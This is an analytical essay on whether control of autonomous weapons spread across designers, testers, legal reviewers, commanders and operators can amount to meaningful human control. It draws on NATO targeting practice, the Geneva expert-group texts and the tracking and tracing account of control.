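# Whether many partial human controls add up to meaningful control of autonomous weapons

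## What meaningful human control is for, and why its parts are spread among many people

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without an operator carrying out those tasks. Many states, campaign groups and scholars want such weapons to be under meaningful human control, which means control good enough to keep their use lawful, prevent unwanted harm, and ensure that someone can fairly be held responsible.

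People disagree about how much control that takes and who must have it. No single person controls everything a modern weapon does. Engineers decide what its sensors will count as a target, testers find out how often the sensors err, lawyers review the design, planners choose where to send it, a commander approves the mission and an operator launches it. Some writers, including the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, look for meaningful control in that whole organisation rather than in the operator. On their view, a weapon that picks its own targets can still be under meaningful human control, but if they are wrong, an army could assign people to all of these roles and still have nobody in control.

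### What makes a weapon autonomous

The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). A remotely piloted drone is usually not an autonomous weapon, because its pilot watches a video feed, chooses the target, and fires.

Such weapons need not involve artificial intelligence, and some are old. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) gives the example of Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy has used since 1980. It searches for incoming threats, tracks them and fires without operator input during the engagement. The paper also lists Harpy and HAROP, two Israeli loitering munitions, which are flying warheads that circle over an area until their sensors find something to attack. In each case, people define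 the kind of target beforehand in a target profile (a type of vehicle, say, or a radar signal), and the weapon searches for things that match.

States have discussed these weapons for over a decade in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's expert group drafted a characterisation in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, that covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target with no human operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks". Two notes to the draft add that a system still qualifies even if an operator set the parameters of the target, and even if it can be used only to destroy objects.

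The group's final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, keeps the three tasks but changes the wording around them. Aurel Sari compares the versions in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The components now need only be "operating together", and the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Sari worries that the looser wording could cover sensors and software just because they might supply information to a weapon.

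A munition built to wreck equipment probably still falls within the characterisation, even though the characterisation mentions loss of life. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, the group's Chair explained on the session's last day that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them and that a system's design purpose does not matter. A munition meant for radars would then be included if its warhead can kill the crew. The Chair also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have picked out themselves and a class of targets within which the system determines what to strike. A system that chooses within a class remains inside the characterisation.

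None of this is binding law yet. In November 2026 the treaty's Review Conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument but did not settle its legal nature, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). In the meantime, existing law on armed conflict applies to these weapons.

The definition is useful for the question of control because it excludes so little human involvement. It removes only the operator, and only from three tasks. The people who wrote the target profile, tested the sensor, drew the search area and set the time limit are still involved, and their decisions shape each strike. Sari argues that even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, neither identification nor selection is fully automated, because humans begin narrowing down the possible targets and the machine finishes. That description seems right,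 but it doesn't establish whether those humans controlled the result.

### Where the phrase came from

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), credit Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, with putting meaningful human control at the centre of the debate through a series of papers, including one from April 2013 on British government policy. The organisation, named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons, wanted the control to apply to individual attacks.

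Several governments that had shown little interest in calls for a ban were immediately interested in the phrase "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute this partly to its vagueness, which let states with different positions use the same words. It also allowed diplomats to ask what humans must do, without first having a long argument about where automation ends and autonomy begins. But nobody had said what "meaningful" required, and six years later Amoroso and Tamburrini still thought the requirement "little more than an empty box".

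It did have some content, though, mostly about what fails to qualify. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for the Geneva delegates, Roff and Moyes, the latter then managing partner of Article 36, trace the requirement to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates they should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control.

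An operator could sit at a console and press a button whenever a light shows that the software has found a target. Engineers would describe this person as "in the loop", since no attack would happen without the button press. But the operator would not know what the software had found or what was next to it, and would never have grounds for declining. An electrical relay wired to the light would produce the same attacks, so keeping a human there would achieve none of what people hoped to gain from it.

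Roff and Moyes say that, for an operator to have meaningful control, the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent; the user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the weapon and the surroundings; someone should be able to act and intervene in time; and people should face consequences for what they do or fail to do. Most of this cannot come from the operator. Predictability comes from designers and testers, information about the surroundings from intelligence staff, and accountability from the command structure and the courts. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that one person's judgement and action are easier to picture, but that in reality different people are likely to act at different points in the process.

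So the reasoning that ruled out the button-presser also counts against relying on a single controller. But Roff and Moyes would not spread control without limit. They also hold that each individual attack needs human legal judgement at the tactical level, close to the fighting, and that orders from higher up cannot replace it. The Geneva drafters tried to keep both ideas by including human judgement and control across a weapon's life cycle (every stage from requirement and design to use and later modification) and a legal assessment by a human. The final version dropped the references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

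### Three purposes, which can come apart

Whether human control is good enough depends on what it is for. People who defend the requirement for meaningful human control usually have several purposes in mind, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

Control should prevent unwanted harm. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a fail-safe role, in which humans stop a malfunction from causing an attack on protected people or excessive collateral damage. A weapon that works exactly as its makers intended can also kill the wrong people if circumstances have changed since launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise this problem for loitering munitions in particular, because the conditions that justified activating one may lapse while it is still in the air.

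Control should also secure the legal judgements that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires for an attack. Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, including by doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

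These duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, never on machines, as the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed. Their timing makes them hard to meet with an autonomous weapon. Sari points out that nobody can weigh proportionality until the target is known to be a military objective, and he argues that the duty to verify attaches to the specific person or object attacked. On that view, a commander who sends a weapon to look for any member of a category cannot have finished verifying at launch. Sari reads the International Committee of the Red Cross as suggesting that the operator must complete the verification before launching. Either way, somebody must have judged the attack with the necessary facts, and a lawyer's involvement at some stage is not enough.

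Finally, control should ensure that someone can fairly be held responsible for what the weapon does. An army can always name someone, but blaming that person is fair only if they knew, or should have known, what might happen and had some real power to change it. Criminal law is stricter and generally requires a guilty state of mind. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect cases in which a weapon does something that would have been a crime if a human had chosen it, but no court could establish that anyone had a guilty state of mind.

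Their own list of purposes differs from this one only in having moral agency in place of the legal judgements. They hold that a moral agent, not an artificial one, should make decisions that affect people's lives, out of respect for those people's dignity. This demands more than legality. A reader who accepts it will be harder to satisfy with control spread among many people, because perhaps none of them decided to kill the particular person targeted. The legal purpose has a practical advantage, since an assessor can check it for a given weapon by finding out who judged what and when.

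A set of contributions may serve one purpose and fail another. Take an invented loitering munition that searches for air-defence radars:

- Its engineers build an excellent sensor and its planners confine it to an empty stretch of desert. It hits radars and nothing else. But the planners left proportionality to the lawyer, and the lawyer reviewed only the weapon in general, so nobody ever considered this attack. The contributors prevented harm without making the legal judgement.
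- A commander who knows the munition thoroughly reads a warning that refugees have entered the search area, and launches anyway. Finding someone responsible is easy. The refugees are no safer for it.
- Everyone does careful work, and shortly after launch the radar's crew park it beside a clinic. The commander may well have met every legal duty, given what anyone could feasibly have known. The clinic burns all the same.

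The purposes of human control need separate checks, because an assessor who asks only whether the munition is "under human control" will get a muddled answer in all of these cases.

### Thin contributions and many hands

Here, a contribution is anything one person or team does to shape what the weapon does, such as a design choice, a test, an approval or a launch. A contribution is thin if it doesn't by itself give that person or team enough knowledge, time or power to control the outcome.

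People's contributions to control can be limited for different reasons. The engineer who sets the threshold at which a signal counts as an enemy radar affects every strike the munition will make, but doesn't know where those strikes will happen. The commander knows the place and the reason for the attack, but has to trust the sensor. The operator can refuse to launch, but perhaps with only a minute to decide and only a screen to go by. These limits come from dividing the work, as armed forces and other large organisations have always done, not from negligence. The result is distributed control, meaning control spread over several people and stages, with no single decisive controller.

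Dividing the work creates the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. Amoroso and Tamburrini list the possible defendants after an unlawful strike: the operator, the commander overseeing the mission, and the people who developed, manufactured and procured the weapon. Each may plead a limited role, or point to the system's complexity and its unpredictable behaviour in battle. An investigation can expose false pleas, but if they are all true, investigators may find that a family was killed even though each person did a small task reasonably well.

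The question is whether the contributors can have meaningful human control together if none of them has it alone, and what relations between them this would require.

Partial controls can add up to meaningful control even when each person's share is small, but involving many people is not enough. Ten people who each press a button when a light goes on provide no more control than one. By contrast, nobody at an airline can keep a flight safe alone, but a mechanic and a pilot can do so together because the mechanic's findings about the turbine reach the pilot, who understands them and can refuse to take off.

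The second half of the question therefore matters more. Philosophers have proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. Tracing requires that its actions lead back to at least one person who understands both the system and their own answerability for it. In the case of the radar munition, the engineer knows which civilian signals the sensor tends to mistake for a radar. Much depends on whether the commander also knows this while there is still time to choose a different search area.

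## Listing who controls what, from design to strike

An assessor judging whether a weapon is under meaningful human control should first list the people who shape what it does and record what each one decides, what they know when they decide it, and what they can still stop. Job titles are too vague for this. "A lawyer approved it" could mean that a lawyer spent a month on the test data or only signed a form, and the approval could cover the weapon in general or a particular attack.

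Ordinary bombing is a good case to practise on, because most people assume that a pilot in a cockpit controls the bombs. Merel Ekelhof examines that assumption in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog that gives her own views.

### An F-16 mission, step by step

In Ekelhof's scenario, an F-16 pilot flies out at night, in thick cloud and heavy rain, to bomb a military compound. The F-16 carries JDAMs, bombs that use satellite signals to steer to coordinates loaded before release. The compound can't move, and planners have had time to study it. They expect little collateral damage if everyone follows the precautions they prescribed.

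Many people have worked on a strike before the pilot hears of it. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, describes the six-phase targeting cycle that NATO forces follow. The alliance's political council first approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military stores. In phase one, the joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns the council's guidance into military objectives. In phase two, staff study how the enemy's forces depend on one another, propose targets, check the intelligence behind each and ask whether attacking it would comply with the law and the rules of engagement. A board that typically includes legal and political advisers discusses the results, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends each target. Specialists choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage in phase three, and the commander assigns the target to a unit in phase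 four. The unit plans and flies the mission in phase five. Phase six is assessment, which feeds into the next round of objectives. Ekelhof suggests that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 percent of this work.

The pilot joins in phase five, at a briefing, and studies a target package that other people prepared. The package describes the compound and gives its coordinates, the aim points, the collateral damage estimate, the recommended number and type of weapons, and the weather forecast.

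The flight itself has six steps, which militaries call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To find the compound, the pilot flies to the weapon's envelope, the area from which the bomb can reach the target. The coordinates are already in the system, so this is mostly navigation. Fixing a target normally means pointing sensors at it to identify it positively. In this weather the pilot typically doesn't confirm the target by eye and relies on the aircraft's systems, the bomb's guidance and the staff who validated the target before take-off. Tracking means keeping the identification up to date. This takes no effort with a building, so the pilot keeps flying.

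The step called "target" includes considering the law, collateral damage and the risk to friendly forces, but the intelligence staff, legal advisers and commander have already done this. The pilot only loads the coordinates and the bomb's impact course, angle and velocity. Because planners rated the risk as low, the pilot may have permission to release the bomb without asking a superior during the flight. The low estimate therefore helps to justify the attack and also removes a chance for someone else to review it.

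The pilot waits until the aircraft is inside the envelope and the computer indicates the best moment, then presses the release switch. The bomb navigates on its own from there. The pilot probably never sees the compound or anything near it, so can add little to the assessment beyond reporting whether the bomb hit. Other people may have to collect evidence of what it did.

The pilot does not gather intelligence on the target or analyse the law during the flight. The pilot's power to stop the attack is also limited, although the ICRC post doesn't discuss this. Presumably the pilot could keep the bomb on the aircraft if a warning light came on or somebody radioed with bad news. But the pilot can't see the compound's yard, and so couldn't spot a stronger reason to stop, such as a bus full of visitors there.

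This mission was also comparatively well informed. When a target turns up unexpectedly, controllers brief the pilot in the air and give only the information the attack requires. The pilot may not know what kind of target it is or why it is being attacked. Ekelhof adds that the pilot's role in keeping the attack lawful may be very different in such missions.

### What the mission proves

Ekelhof concludes that control over an attack is distributed across the people, and sometimes the technologies, involved in the different phases of targeting. She suggests it may be better to ask whether the military organisation can ensure meaningful human control over critical targeting decisions than whether the operator has such control.

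Her evidence for the description is good. She interviewed or talked with more than fifty practitioners, including targeting staff, pilots and other operators, intelligence officers, commanders and legal advisers of several nationalities. She also took targeting courses, attended conferences, joined wargames and observed exercises. Few outsiders get this access, and she could not have learned from published doctrine alone how little the pilot does. The F-16 vignette, though, illustrates a routine and doesn't reconstruct a particular strike. Interviews can establish who is supposed to check what, but they are a poor way to find out how often a check catches a mistake.

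Armed forces do divide control in this way, but that doesn't show that the result is good enough. Readers can draw opposite conclusions from the F-16 mission. One might argue that the mission was properly controlled even though the pilot contributed little, so an autonomous weapon whose operator contributes equally little can be properly controlled too. Another might reply that the pilot is uncomfortably similar to the person who presses a button whenever a light goes on. In that case, control over bombing was already weak, and an autonomous weapon would have the same problem.

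The case can't settle this, because the answer depends on whether the planners were working from recent intelligence, whether anyone carefully weighed the civilian risk of this attack, and whether news of a change would have reached the cockpit. The vignette takes these things for granted. Roff and Moyes had already listed the underlying issue as an open one in 2016, when they asked how far present practice should shape expectations, given that human control over existing weapons is limited too.

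Ekelhof doesn't claim that distributing control is sufficient, or that a well-planned mission is necessarily a controlled one. She says that when the pilot releases the weapon, the act may fall short of an informed decision, or it may qualify as one because the pilot anticipates a particular effect on a known target. She also thinks meaningful human control can still serve as a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, provided that people consider the whole distribution of control when they apply it.

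Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, criticise a position that goes further. The Dutch or "wider loop" approach, as they call it, holds that commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan the attack. They judge this overly permissive, partly because they object to using a single formula for every weapon and every use. That objection leaves open whether planning could be enough for some attacks, and the fixed compound is about the most favourable example for the view that it could.

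The F-16 mission is a favourable case because other people know what the pilot doesn't. An analyst has studied the compound, a legal adviser has considered it, and the coordinates specify only that compound. If planners send out a munition to search for and hit radars, they know the kind of target and the area, but perhaps nobody knows at launch which radar it will hit or who will be standing beside it. The F-16 mission shows that people other than the operator can have the necessary knowledge, but it doesn't support the idea that an attack can go ahead when nobody has it.

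A defender of distributed control could answer that planners don't need to know the particular radar if they choose the area and hours so that any radar found there would be an acceptable target. This is a decent answer in an empty desert, but a weaker one the more people there are in the area. It also assumes that the weapon can tell a radar from everything else, which Ekelhof's planners didn't have to worry about. To check that, the assessor has to go back to the people who built and tested the weapon.

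### How far Ekelhof's list reaches

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* expressly covers only tasks and decisions within the targeting process. Ekelhof leaves out defensive systems such as the Phalanx gun because their crews don't go through an elaborate targeting process before the systems fire. This is a large omission for a list of who controls what. Engineers and the crew make most of the human choices about what Phalanx will shoot at when they design it and set it up, so a list of targeting staff would be nearly empty.

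Her later work has a similar focus. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof 2019) examines meaningful human control in operational practice. The subtitle of her doctoral thesis, *The Distributed Conduct of War* (2019), refers to human control and legal compliance "in targeting". *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli 2020), an infographic for the UN's disarmament research institute, sets out military decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels. It would be safer not to cite her for the claim that an engineer's or a tester's work is part of meaningful human control.

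Her own material suggests a reason to look further back. Targeting staff already use a program called DCiDE to estimate collateral damage and the Capability Analysis Tool to estimate how effective a weapon will be. A figure in the pilot's briefing may come from such software, in which case the programmers who chose its assumptions have influenced the strike, though they would not appear on a list of targeting staff. The programmers of an autonomous weapon matter far more, because their software does part of what analysts did for the compound.

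### Lists that cover the weapon's whole life

Roff and Moyes arrange human control in three layers: before, during and after conflict. The first covers design, development, acquisition and training. In the second, commanders use those weapons and that training in particular attacks. The third consists of accountability systems. This framework adds to the targeting cycle the people who buy the weapon, those who train its users, and the investigators and courts that deal with the aftermath. Investigators can't stop a strike that has already happened, but people who expect consequences may behave differently beforehand.

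The first layer also includes the easily overlooked task of writing guidance on where to use a weapon. Roff and Moyes point out that a weapon is predictable only in circumstances that people understand, so it should come with such guidance and with limits on its use. The inventory should name whoever writes the guidance. Roff and Moyes concede, however, that there was no common agreement on what form of human control designers should build in, so the inventory can include a design team that nobody has told what to make controllable.

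Roff returned to the subject in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, written after a conference in Vienna. She insists that meaningful human control was always about processes and rules that humans create and govern, not physical control of the weapon. No archer controls an arrow after releasing it. This is a fair correction to anyone who would list only the people who operate the weapon. But every army has rules, and listing them all would make the inventory too long to be useful, so a rule belongs on it only if someone can point to a decision that it changes.

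Australia submitted a longer list, called the "System of Control", in Geneva in 2019. Sanders (2024), a lawyer who spent decades in the Australian Army, describes its nine stages in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*. The list starts with the government's strategic priorities and goes on through testing and legal review to rules of engagement and targeting directives, which tell forces when and how they may attack. Evaluation after the action feeds back into all the stages. The sequence may take decades. Sanders compares it with issuing a rifle, which reaches a soldier only after a government has decided to buy it and others have checked that it works, that its normal use is lawful and that the soldier can handle it.

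The most useful thing to add to the list is how one stage depends on another. In Sanders's example of proportionality, the military value of a strike changes with the time, the place and the state of the fighting, so nobody can settle it in a laboratory. But designers or commanders can add a control that prevents the weapon from attacking where nobody can adequately assess those factors. On this view, a weapon could lawfully strike with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it, although Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* rejects the idea that earlier input can replace control in use. The list should name both the person who sets an early limit and the person who must later enforce it. For example, if a reviewer approves a weapon for uninhabited areas only, someone at a later stage must know about that limit and enforce it.

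According to Sanders, Australia's scheme lacks standards. Testers can measure how often a bullet hits within a given distance, and a reviewer can decide whether that rate is acceptable. The reviewer of an autonomous weapon has more to decide, including whether the software recognises the programmed objects well enough and whether it can break off an attack if something else appears within the area the warhead would damage. There is no agreed standard for either. Sanders also observes that the nine stages largely describe how a modern military already acquires and uses weapons. This makes the scheme easy to adopt, but a ministry could adopt it without changing anything.

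A paper the United Kingdom submitted in Geneva in 2018 used the word "touchpoints" for the places where people and machines interact over the life of a weapon. Before the April session of that year, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants a treaty, had already used the word when it asked states to identify the touchpoints through which humans could exercise the necessary control. In 2024 the UK government still held that human judgement would always be necessary throughout an autonomous weapon's development and use.

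A touchpoint is a useful unit because it is smaller than a stage, so an assessor can ask when it happened, who was there and what they could change. But some touchpoints matter far more than others, and they may also be concentrated in one period. Moyes (2020), in *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response*, found useful detail on human control scattered through British statements. Yet in its *Letter to the UK government*, about a later British paper, Article 36 was concerned that the control might focus disproportionately on early research and development. An assessor can check for this by dating every contribution. If the last substantial one came three years before the strike, the people who made the substantial contributions could not have known what the target area would look like that day.

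The design list and the targeting list also need to refer to each other, because both could be complete and accurate even if the designers and planners had never exchanged a document. Planners rely on designers to tell them what a weapon can do before they choose it. Designers can build in the right limits only if planners have told them how they intend to use the weapon.

An article by Lena Trabucco for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, shows how much a list of controls can miss. In her imagined case, an AI-equipped Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It sends the operator a request to authorise a strike. The operator is still thinking with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone fires without an answer, killing six noncombatants.

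Trabucco objects that public discussion would centre on the operator, and she turns to the developers and the campaign planner who authorised such strikes in remote areas. She examines three stages: design and development, operational planning, and tactical planning and engagement. She doesn't treat testing and legal review as separate stages, but she adds the people who design the operator's screen, since an operator may react differently to "95 percent likely to be an enemy" than to "5 percent likely not to be", though both give the same estimate.

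The most important decision in her story was that the drone would fire if the operator gave no answer, and she doesn't tie that decision to any one of the people she names. With the opposite setting, the same hesitation would have spared the vehicle. The choice might have been a programmer's default, a line in the requirement or an option in the mission plan, so an assessor who goes through the roles one by one could easily miss it. It also helps to work backwards from each thing the weapon can do to the person who decided that it should.

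Trabucco denies suggesting that the stages together constitute meaningful human control. Her article supports looking at more people, but she leaves it to others to argue that their shares of control add up.

### The radar-hunting munition

The invented loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead, launched from a truck. An army wants to use it to open a path for its own aircraft through enemy air defences.

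The munition's receiver detects radar pulses and compares them with a library of recorded enemy signals. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the munition dives at the source, and its warhead can kill the crew as well as wreck the radar. It can search for two hours within a 20-by-20-kilometre square (invented figures). It has no camera. The operator sees its position and status on a screen and can order it to break off, but only while the radio link works and before the final dive. If the enemy jams the link, the munition keeps searching.

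Six contributors shape what it does.

| Contributor | Decides | Knows | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement writer | That the munition should hunt air-defence radars, for how long, and that it must keep working under jamming | The military need and the enemy's equipment in general; nothing yet about how this sensor errs | The project, or a feature of it, years before any strike |
| Design and data team | Which recordings go into the library, where the threshold lies, what the operator's screen displays and what happens when the link fails | How the matching works, where the recordings are sparse and which civilian radars resemble military ones; not where anyone will use it | Some kinds of attack, by building in limits on area and time; no individual strike |
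| Tester | Which signals and conditions to try, and how to report the failures | How often the sensor erred in the trials; little about conditions outside them | Acceptance, by withholding a pass, unless a superior accepts the risk |
| Legal reviewer | Whether the army can use the munition lawfully, and on what conditions | The law, the test report and the designers' explanations; not the future missions | Entry into service, if superiors follow the advice; certain uses, if planners receive and obey the conditions |
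| Planning commander | Whether to use it on this mission, in which area and at what hours, and whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable | The purpose of the attack and the latest intelligence on the area; the sensor only through reports | The mission, until launch; afterwards only by reaching the operator in time |
| Launching operator | Whether to launch when the order comes, and whether to break off | The munition's status and any late warnings; not which radar it will choose or what is nearby | The launch, and then the search while the link holds |

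A real inventory would be longer. This table groups the intelligence analysts with the planning commander they work for, and it leaves out the minister who paid for the munition, the instructors who trained the operator and anyone who investigates afterwards. A real inventory would also need evidence for each cell. "Can stop the mission" should mean that the commander has the authority to stop it, would learn of a reason to do so in time and could use that authority without ruinous consequences. An assessor may find that the commander has less control in practice than under the regulations.

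Even in this simplified table, the people who know most about the sensor's mistakes have no say over the strike, and it is not clear that anyone listed has the understanding that the tracing condition requires.

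## Testing whether anyone both understands the weapon and answers for it

All six contributors could be knowledgeable and conscientious and still not control the munition. The person who expects to answer for a strike may not be one of the people who understand the munition's sensor. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a way to detect this problem. They built their theory of meaningful human control from an older debate about when people control their own actions.

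### Guidance control

Compatibilists think people can be responsible for a choice shaped by genes, upbringing and circumstance, provided it came about in the right way. Some other philosophers hold that people are responsible only for choices that escape those influences. The compatibilist view suits the problem of weapons better. If responsibility depended on a special power that only humans have, people might not be responsible for any decision left to a machine, and there would be little to investigate.

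In an influential compatibilist account from 1998, Fischer and Ravizza argued that responsibility requires guidance control, which depends on the mechanism, or process, that led the person to act.

The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons, which means that if there were a strong reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it in a broad enough range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble outside, agree that they ought to help, and find it almost impossible to leave the house. The phobia stops them from acting on that reason, so it would be unfair to blame them for not helping.

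The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make it theirs by seeing, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may react to them morally as a result. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. A person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on chance, so they are still responsible for the result.

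Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism beyond the person's head to include the machine that carries out part of the decision. They draw on theories in which the mind extends into tools, but their argument hardly depends on these theories. A commander who sends a munition to find a radar has left part of a decision to it, whether or not the mind extends into tools. Once the mechanism includes the munition, responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition.

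### Tracking

A good record doesn't show that a system responds to the right things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge to explain what more is needed. A viewer watches Federer close in on victory over Nadal at Wimbledon, goes to get a coffee, comes back to see him serving for the match, and switches off. In fact, rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, which Federer won. He later wins this year's match too. The viewer's belief that Federer is champion is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

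Nozick therefore adds two conditionals about what would have happened in other circumstances:

- If the claim were false, the person would not believe it.
- If the claim were true, the person would believe it.

The second condition requires more than it seems to, because it also covers slightly different situations in which the claim stays true. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replace the viewer with a military system and use the claim that children are present at the target. The system tracks this fact if it would report children when they were there and would not when they weren't.

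A system can get every answer right in testing and still fail later. Software trained on labelled photographs of huskies and wolves classified new pictures without a mistake, but it relied on snow to tell them apart. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies didn't, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. More test pictures of the same kind would not have exposed this flaw. A tester would have had to think of using a picture of a dog in an unusual setting.

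The system has to track the moral reasons of the relevant humans as well as the facts. If their reasons for an attack no longer hold, the attack should stop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want this responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, however much software lies between the person and the effect. They don't require perfect reliability, but somebody has to decide how much is enough for a given purpose, and they give no figure.

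The weapon needn't do all of this alone, because the system includes its users and surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still satisfy tracking on roads with separate cycle lanes. The users' knowledge matters too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a fuel gauge that always shows ten percent more fuel than the tank holds. It tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew unaware of it. By the same reasoning, whether a radar receiver satisfies tracking could depend on what its commander knows.

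### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash. The driver is still to blame, because responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink, knowing they would drive. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead. The example suits weapons because it shows that a person can be responsible without having control at the last moment. A commander who can't recall a munition, for instance, may still have to answer for launching it.

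In the first version of that story, only one person's choices matter, but many people shape a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to an airliner with a collision avoidance system that reacts in a split second and that pilots normally defer to. Pilots should check beforehand that the aircraft will let them do their duty, or have someone check it for them. They can't inspect everything, so they rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of these people failed in their task, responsibility for an accident may trace back to them. Designers must not make the users' checks impossible or unduly difficult.

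The resulting condition is that, among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there is at least one who:

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects and their own role.

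This person may be anywhere in the chain, from the design office to the launch site. Tracing therefore does not require the person to be the operator, which helps the case for distributed control. But the same person must have both kinds of understanding at the same time.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody both understands the weapon and answers for it. The programmers are well aware of the weapon's limits, but don't feel responsible for its use because they assume that commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. Nobody intends any misuse. Each kind of understanding exists somewhere in the organisation, yet the weapon is outside meaningful human control, and arguably nobody can fairly be held responsible.

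The programmer's understanding of the weapon and the commander's responsibility for it don't add up to meaningful control. The programmer has a warning but sees no need to press it on anyone, so it hasn't reached the commander, who would act on it. After a bad strike, the programmer can truthfully say that someone else decided to attack, and the commander that the weapon's behaviour came as a surprise.

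One could object that organisations often act well on knowledge that no single member has. Suppose an engineer must check every search area for civilian radars that confuse the sensor, and the commander must obey if the engineer objects. The commander then avoids those strikes without learning anything about sensors. This suggests that the commander's understanding needn't be technical, and it may be enough to know that the munition is unsafe wherever the engineer says so. But the commander must also know whether the engineer has checked the area, because the lack of an objection could mean either that the area is clear or that the engineer never received the map.

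### Roorda's argument from procedure

Some writers think armies already have what they need. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that the law of armed conflict requires lawful results, not a weapon that can itself distinguish civilians from soldiers or weigh proportionality. People can secure those results by deciding where and when to use a weapon of limited ability.

His argument rests on what he calls the central decision, the last one before humans lose their influence over the violent effects. For a cruise missile that its users can reprogram in flight, this comes some time after launch. For a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks, it comes at launch. The decision-maker must judge whether the expected effects will meet the legal and operational requirements. To do that, they need to know those requirements, the present situation, how the weapon will function,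 how the situation may change before it strikes, and how accurate the intelligence is. If they aren't convinced, they should postpone or cancel the attack, or change the plan. Planners can shrink the area, shorten the mission, or restrict it to targets that don't resemble anything civilian nearby.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with much of this. In particular, they accept that someone can be in control without being close to the effect in time or space. They disagree with Roorda's apparent assumption that present practices will keep any future autonomous weapon under control. A procedure can require a commander to assess the weapon, but it can't ensure that the commander is able to. They borrow a list from Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, of what a general would have to consider before using such weapons:

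- their range, accuracy and explosive power compared with human-operated weapons, and the possible presence of civilians;
- their ability to comply with humanitarian law in that particular place;
- whether the mission calls for closer human supervision;
- whether the general or the staff could deactivate them immediately;
- how robust their software is, and whether the enemy could tamper with it or take control;
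- how much training the operators or monitors have.

Few generals could work all of this out for themselves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also doubt that commanders will feel responsible just because the rules say they are. They cite work suggesting that people who depend on computers for their decisions may feel less responsible for the consequences. A commander could therefore follow every procedure and still fail both parts of the tracing condition.

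This criticism is slightly unfair to Roorda. In a footnote, he says that commanders and staff should be familiar, to a reasonable standard, with how a weapon would respond to potential situations. He also notes the paradox that the more sophisticated a weapon is, the more a commander may want to restrict it, because its responses are harder to understand. Both sides therefore want the commander to understand the weapon, and they differ mainly over whether existing practice produces that understanding. Neither paper measures how well commanders understand their weapons. Until someone does, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have the safer position, because an assessor who presumes that commanders understand their weapons has no reason to test whether they do.

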